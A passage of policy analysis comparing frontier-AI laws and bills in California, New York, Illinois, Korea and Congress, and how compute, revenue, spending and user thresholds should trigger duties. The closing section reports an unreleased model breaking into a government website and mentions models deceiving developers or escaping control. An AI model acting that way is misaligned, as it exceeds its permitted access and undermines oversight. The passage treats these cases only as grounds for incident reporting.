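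California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

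| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| When it releases a model | Publish basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk |
| At all times | Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers testing, protection against theft and internal use |
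| Reports to the state | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months |

A start-up that trains a model above the threshold before it has any sales therefore has only the duties in the first column. It does not have to explain how it tests the model or protects it from theft.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Harms that build up over millions of separate conversations do not count, so a user threshold would serve little purpose in this law.

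New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). An amendment replaced this size test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The original Act also covered distilled models, which are small models that learn most of their abilities from a larger one, but the amendments of March 2026 removed them, according to Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A distilled model is now covered only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

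The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement about their ownership and contacts, and share the cost of the office that supervises them. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the penalty section refers only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but that section sets no fine for failing to do so.

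Illinois copied both tests in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year to check whether they comply with their own safety frameworks. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it during negotiations, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027 and that the framework and audit duties follow a year later. An earlier version of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave companies that newly became large at least 90 days before their audit duty began.

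The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to let developers write their own safety frameworks, but also a reason to doubt a fixed figure of 10^26, since, as the Center for Data Innovation points out, more efficient training lets developers reach similar capability with much less compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that California still has to make.

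### What revenue stands for

A substance's tonnage reflects both how many people may encounter it and what its seller can afford. Revenue might do the same for AI, because a company with more customers usually earns more. California's legislature used revenue only to reflect what a company can afford. It wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and told the Department of Technology to limit the category of large developers to "well-resourced" ones.

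Revenue would be a poor measure of exposure. A company that charges $20 a month passes $500 million in annual revenue with about 2.1 million subscribers, while one that earns $4 a year per user from advertising needs 125 million users. A company that gives its model away may never reach $500 million, however many people use it.

The test also counts all of the corporate group's sales. A supermarket chain that trained one frontier model to plan its deliveries would be a large frontier developer, even if none of its shoppers used the model. Under REACH, by contrast, a company's sales of one substance do not affect the tonnage band of another.

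Revenue is an incomplete measure of ability to pay because it leaves out investors' money. A start-up that has raised $3 billion and sold nothing can probably afford better security than a struggling company with $600 million in sales, but only the second counts as large under the $500 million threshold. The threshold also takes effect late, since a company that passes it in March keeps the lighter duties until the following January.

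A compute threshold is already a rough test of a developer's resources. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so every frontier developer has had roughly that much to spend or a partner willing to spend it. A second test of wealth is reasonable for duties that mainly produce documents, such as yearly audits, but hard to defend for duties to protect models against theft, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whoever trained it.

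The legislature recognised part of this problem, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need another law. CCIA, a technology industry association, objected to the California and New York bills partly because they did not cover smaller developers and other companies that modify models. CCIA wanted both states to reject the bills, but its objection is an equally good reason to extend them to those companies.

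### Korea's separate triggers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks over the life of the system. The Act also requires a foreign company to appoint a representative in Korea if it passes a revenue threshold or has one million daily users there.

User numbers suit the second duty, appointing a domestic representative. If a foreign chatbot gives bad advice to many Koreans, the government needs someone in the country to contact, regardless of how much compute is behind the chatbot. The threshold of one million people is about one in 50 Koreans, a much smaller share than the Digital Services Act's one in ten people in the EU. Appointing a representative costs far less than a yearly audit, so a low threshold does little damage if it covers some harmless services.

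The weakness is that a company with 20 million daily users in Korea and a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations needs a representative but does not owe the safety duties that depend on compute. The government would have someone to contact, but no new evidence about how the chatbot affects people.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that legal duties should depend on the size of the developer, not on its models, and should cover all of the developer's risky activities. Their sample wording would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that lawmakers could choose another figure, or count only spending on compute.

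Some of their reasons concern risks that no single model creates. A developer might fail to protect an important algorithm from foreign spies, or hire a saboteur. It might also have one model that is skilled at acting on its own but weak in biology, and a less capable one that can provide detailed information about dangerous pathogens. Someone who combined the two could do harm that neither would make possible alone. A law that only requires models to be assessed one at a time may not cover any of these risks.

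Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare AI companies with banks and drug makers. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve each product. A bank's bad decision can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so the law supervises the bank. They think a developer that runs a popular AI service is more like the bank, because it keeps changing the service and must keep defending it against new attacks. The bank comparison fits models that run on the developer's own computers, but a model that anyone can download is closer to the medicine, since the developer has little control over it after release.

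A practical advantage is that the regulator does not have to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update models, so a duty to report on each new one can lead to disputes over which versions qualify. A covered developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, and also before any decision that might cause severe harm.

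A spending test is also less likely than a compute threshold to miss leading developers. A company that produces leading models with less than 10^26 operations each still needs a large research budget, so a $1 billion test would probably cover it. The spending test also avoids two odd results of the revenue test. It covers the start-up with $3 billion from investors once the start-up spends $1 billion of that money, and it does not cover the supermarket chain with one $70 million model.

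A company could try to stay below the limit by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, bankruptcy and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They add that so few firms work at the frontier that this would be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that a small firm may build a dangerous model. If dangerous abilities spread to many developers, rules for the largest ones will not be enough. They say such rules would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own. For systems behind the frontier, they admit that they "do not have any very good answer", though they recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. This is a serious gap, and it could include specialised models such as ESM3.

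Large firms also make many harmless models. A company that spends $1 billion on general-purpose AI may also maintain spam filters and photo-sorting tools, so a duty to test every model would waste most of the effort. Requiring periodic reports on dangerous capabilities avoids that waste, but the company decides which models to cover, so a regulator would need the power to inspect the others.

### Proposals in Congress

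The federal proposals of 2026 initially resembled the state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with those laws. The draft's definition of a frontier model matches California's, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer and include risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill therefore uses criteria for both the model and the company.

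By December, Congress had three major proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before a developer could release an advanced model.

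These plans need two triggers, one to select models for evaluation and another to block them. The first has to work before release, so it can't be based on user numbers for a new service. The second depends on how dangerous a model proves to be. Under a licensing law, a harmless model selected by mistake has to wait for approval. Heim and Koessler's advice to attach only light duties to compute would therefore favour a short evaluation with a deadline.

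In October, the investor David Sacks objected to a different draft, written by Anthropic, that classified models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St., Sacks accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but expected the bill to reach far smaller ones in time. The falling cost of computing supports that prediction.

A size test would answer most of the objection. Anthropic's policy recommendation earlier in the year paired a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP with large AI revenues or research budgets. With such a condition, a start-up could pass the compute threshold without taking on legal duties, while a leading developer could not escape those duties by training more efficiently. A small firm could still produce a dangerous model, as Ball and Ramakrishnan concede.

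The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for a definition based on capabilities and a process for updating it. Such a definition would follow the risk more closely than a fixed number, but developers would find it harder to predict before training whether the law applied to them. Some duties, such as security during training, would therefore still need an earlier trigger.

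### "Either" and "both" in earlier bills

Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers to cover the most widely used models. The effect depends on whether a model must pass just one of the two thresholds or both. Earlier American bills included rules of each kind, but combined compute with cost instead of user numbers.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, according to a California State Assembly analysis. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test was the stricter one. If operations per dollar double every two years, $100 million buys about 2.9 × 10^26 in 2026. As computing got cheaper, the cost test would have kept small developers exempt, but it would also have exempted increasingly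 capable models.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 3444, a model is covered if it passes either 10^26 training operations or $100 million in training cost. At the computing prices given above, the cost test adds nothing, because a model that costs $100 million to train has already passed 10^26 operations. It could matter if a developer paid much more for computing. The bill is unusual in that developers may want to be above the threshold, because those that publish a safety protocol and meet its other conditions would not be liable for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly.

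Another proposal in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to have a public safety and child protection plan. The maker of a popular chatbot could therefore need a plan even if it had not trained a frontier model.

### Eight models under six rules

A third option is a sequence in which compute or capability triggers duties before release and user numbers trigger others afterwards. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposed the first half of this in 2024. Developers would have to test models above a compute threshold, and any restrictions would depend on the results. Like Heim and Koessler, the article rejects user numbers as a first filter, but this doesn't rule out adding them later for harms that only appear with wide use.

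Eight hypothetical models show how the designs differ. Suppose a law has one set of duties to test a model for dangerous capabilities and secure it against theft, and another to study its effects on users. The thresholds are 10^25 operations and 45 million monthly users.

| Model | Operations | Users | Duties it should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading assistant | 2 × 10^26 | 150 million | Both sets |
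| Small free assistant | 3 × 10^24 | 80 million | Study effects |
| Cybersecurity model for vetted customers | 1.5 × 10^26 | 100,000 | Test and secure |
| Unreleased research model | 2 × 10^26 | None | Test and secure |
| Efficient model with leading capabilities | 8 × 10^24 | 2 million | Test and secure |
| Companion chatbot | 6 × 10^23 | 5 million | Study effects |
| Inefficient model with weak capabilities | 3 × 10^25 | 200,000 | Neither |
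| Translation app | 10^23 | 60 million | Neither |

The last column adds up to seven sets of duties. The first four rules below impose both sets on every model they cover, while the sequences impose only the set for the threshold a model has passed.

| Rule | Needed sets imposed | Needed sets missed | Unneeded sets imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Users alone | 3 | 4 | 3 |
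| Either | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Both | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Sequence | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Sequence with two additions | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The "both" rule covers only the leading assistant, and its developer would not have to test or secure the model until 45 million people were using it. Any "both" rule that includes users would apply too late to address dangers that exist before release. Such a rule suits a narrower purpose, such as requiring extra studies of political persuasion, where the harm depends on a persuasive model having a large audience.

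The "either" rule misses only the efficient model and the companion chatbot, but it wastes more effort than any other rule. The small free assistant has to be tested for whether it can help with biological weapons, and the developer of the unreleased model has to study users even though the model has none. The sequence imposes the same five needed sets of duties without most of that waste.

One advantage of the "either" rule is that if the efficient model grew to 50 million users, its developer would have to test it for dangerous capabilities. Under the plain sequence, the developer would only have to study the effects on users, which might reveal nothing about cyberattacks. The last row of the table addresses this by adding a capability criterion, which requires full testing for any model with benchmark scores close to the best, regardless of its compute. It also adds a threshold of one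 million users for companion services, similar to the Chinese rules.

These counts illustrate how the rules work, but they don't estimate how often the rules would fail, because the example deliberately includes models for which compute and user numbers give different results. The counts also give every mistake equal weight. Failing to test a dangerous model could do far more harm than a needless study of a translation app, which the sequence requires because nobody can know in advance that the app is harmless. That study could be short and end once the developer had shown that users faced little risk.

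### Matching duties to triggers

Incident reporting needs the broadest trigger, since a company owes a report only when something has gone wrong. SB 53's trigger is narrow. The theft of a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and developers may choose whether to report incidents with models trained using fewer than 10^26 operations. If an unreleased model broke into a government website, as OpenAI's did in Australia, that would probably not qualify either unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. A state that wants early warnings would have to require companies to report thefts and break-ins even when no one has been hurt.

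A company's small size can be a reason to lower its compliance costs. A small developer could get more time to prepare, or a government evaluator instead of a private auditor, but it should still have to secure a dangerous model.

| Duty | Trigger that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Training compute, or benchmark scores close to the best models', before release or extensive internal use | Dangerous capabilities can cause harm with few users or none |
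| Security of weights (the model's parameters) | Planned training compute at first, then the results of capability tests | A thief can strike during training, and nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Incident reporting | Compute or capability for severe incidents, including internal ones, and a low user threshold for harm to users | Reports are cheap, and both kinds of incident can give early warning |
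| Audits of effects on users | User numbers, with a lower threshold for companion services | Auditors need enough users to measure rare harms, and the total harm grows with use |
| Researcher access | User numbers | Large services have enough data for independent studies, while data from a few users reveals little and is harder to keep anonymous |
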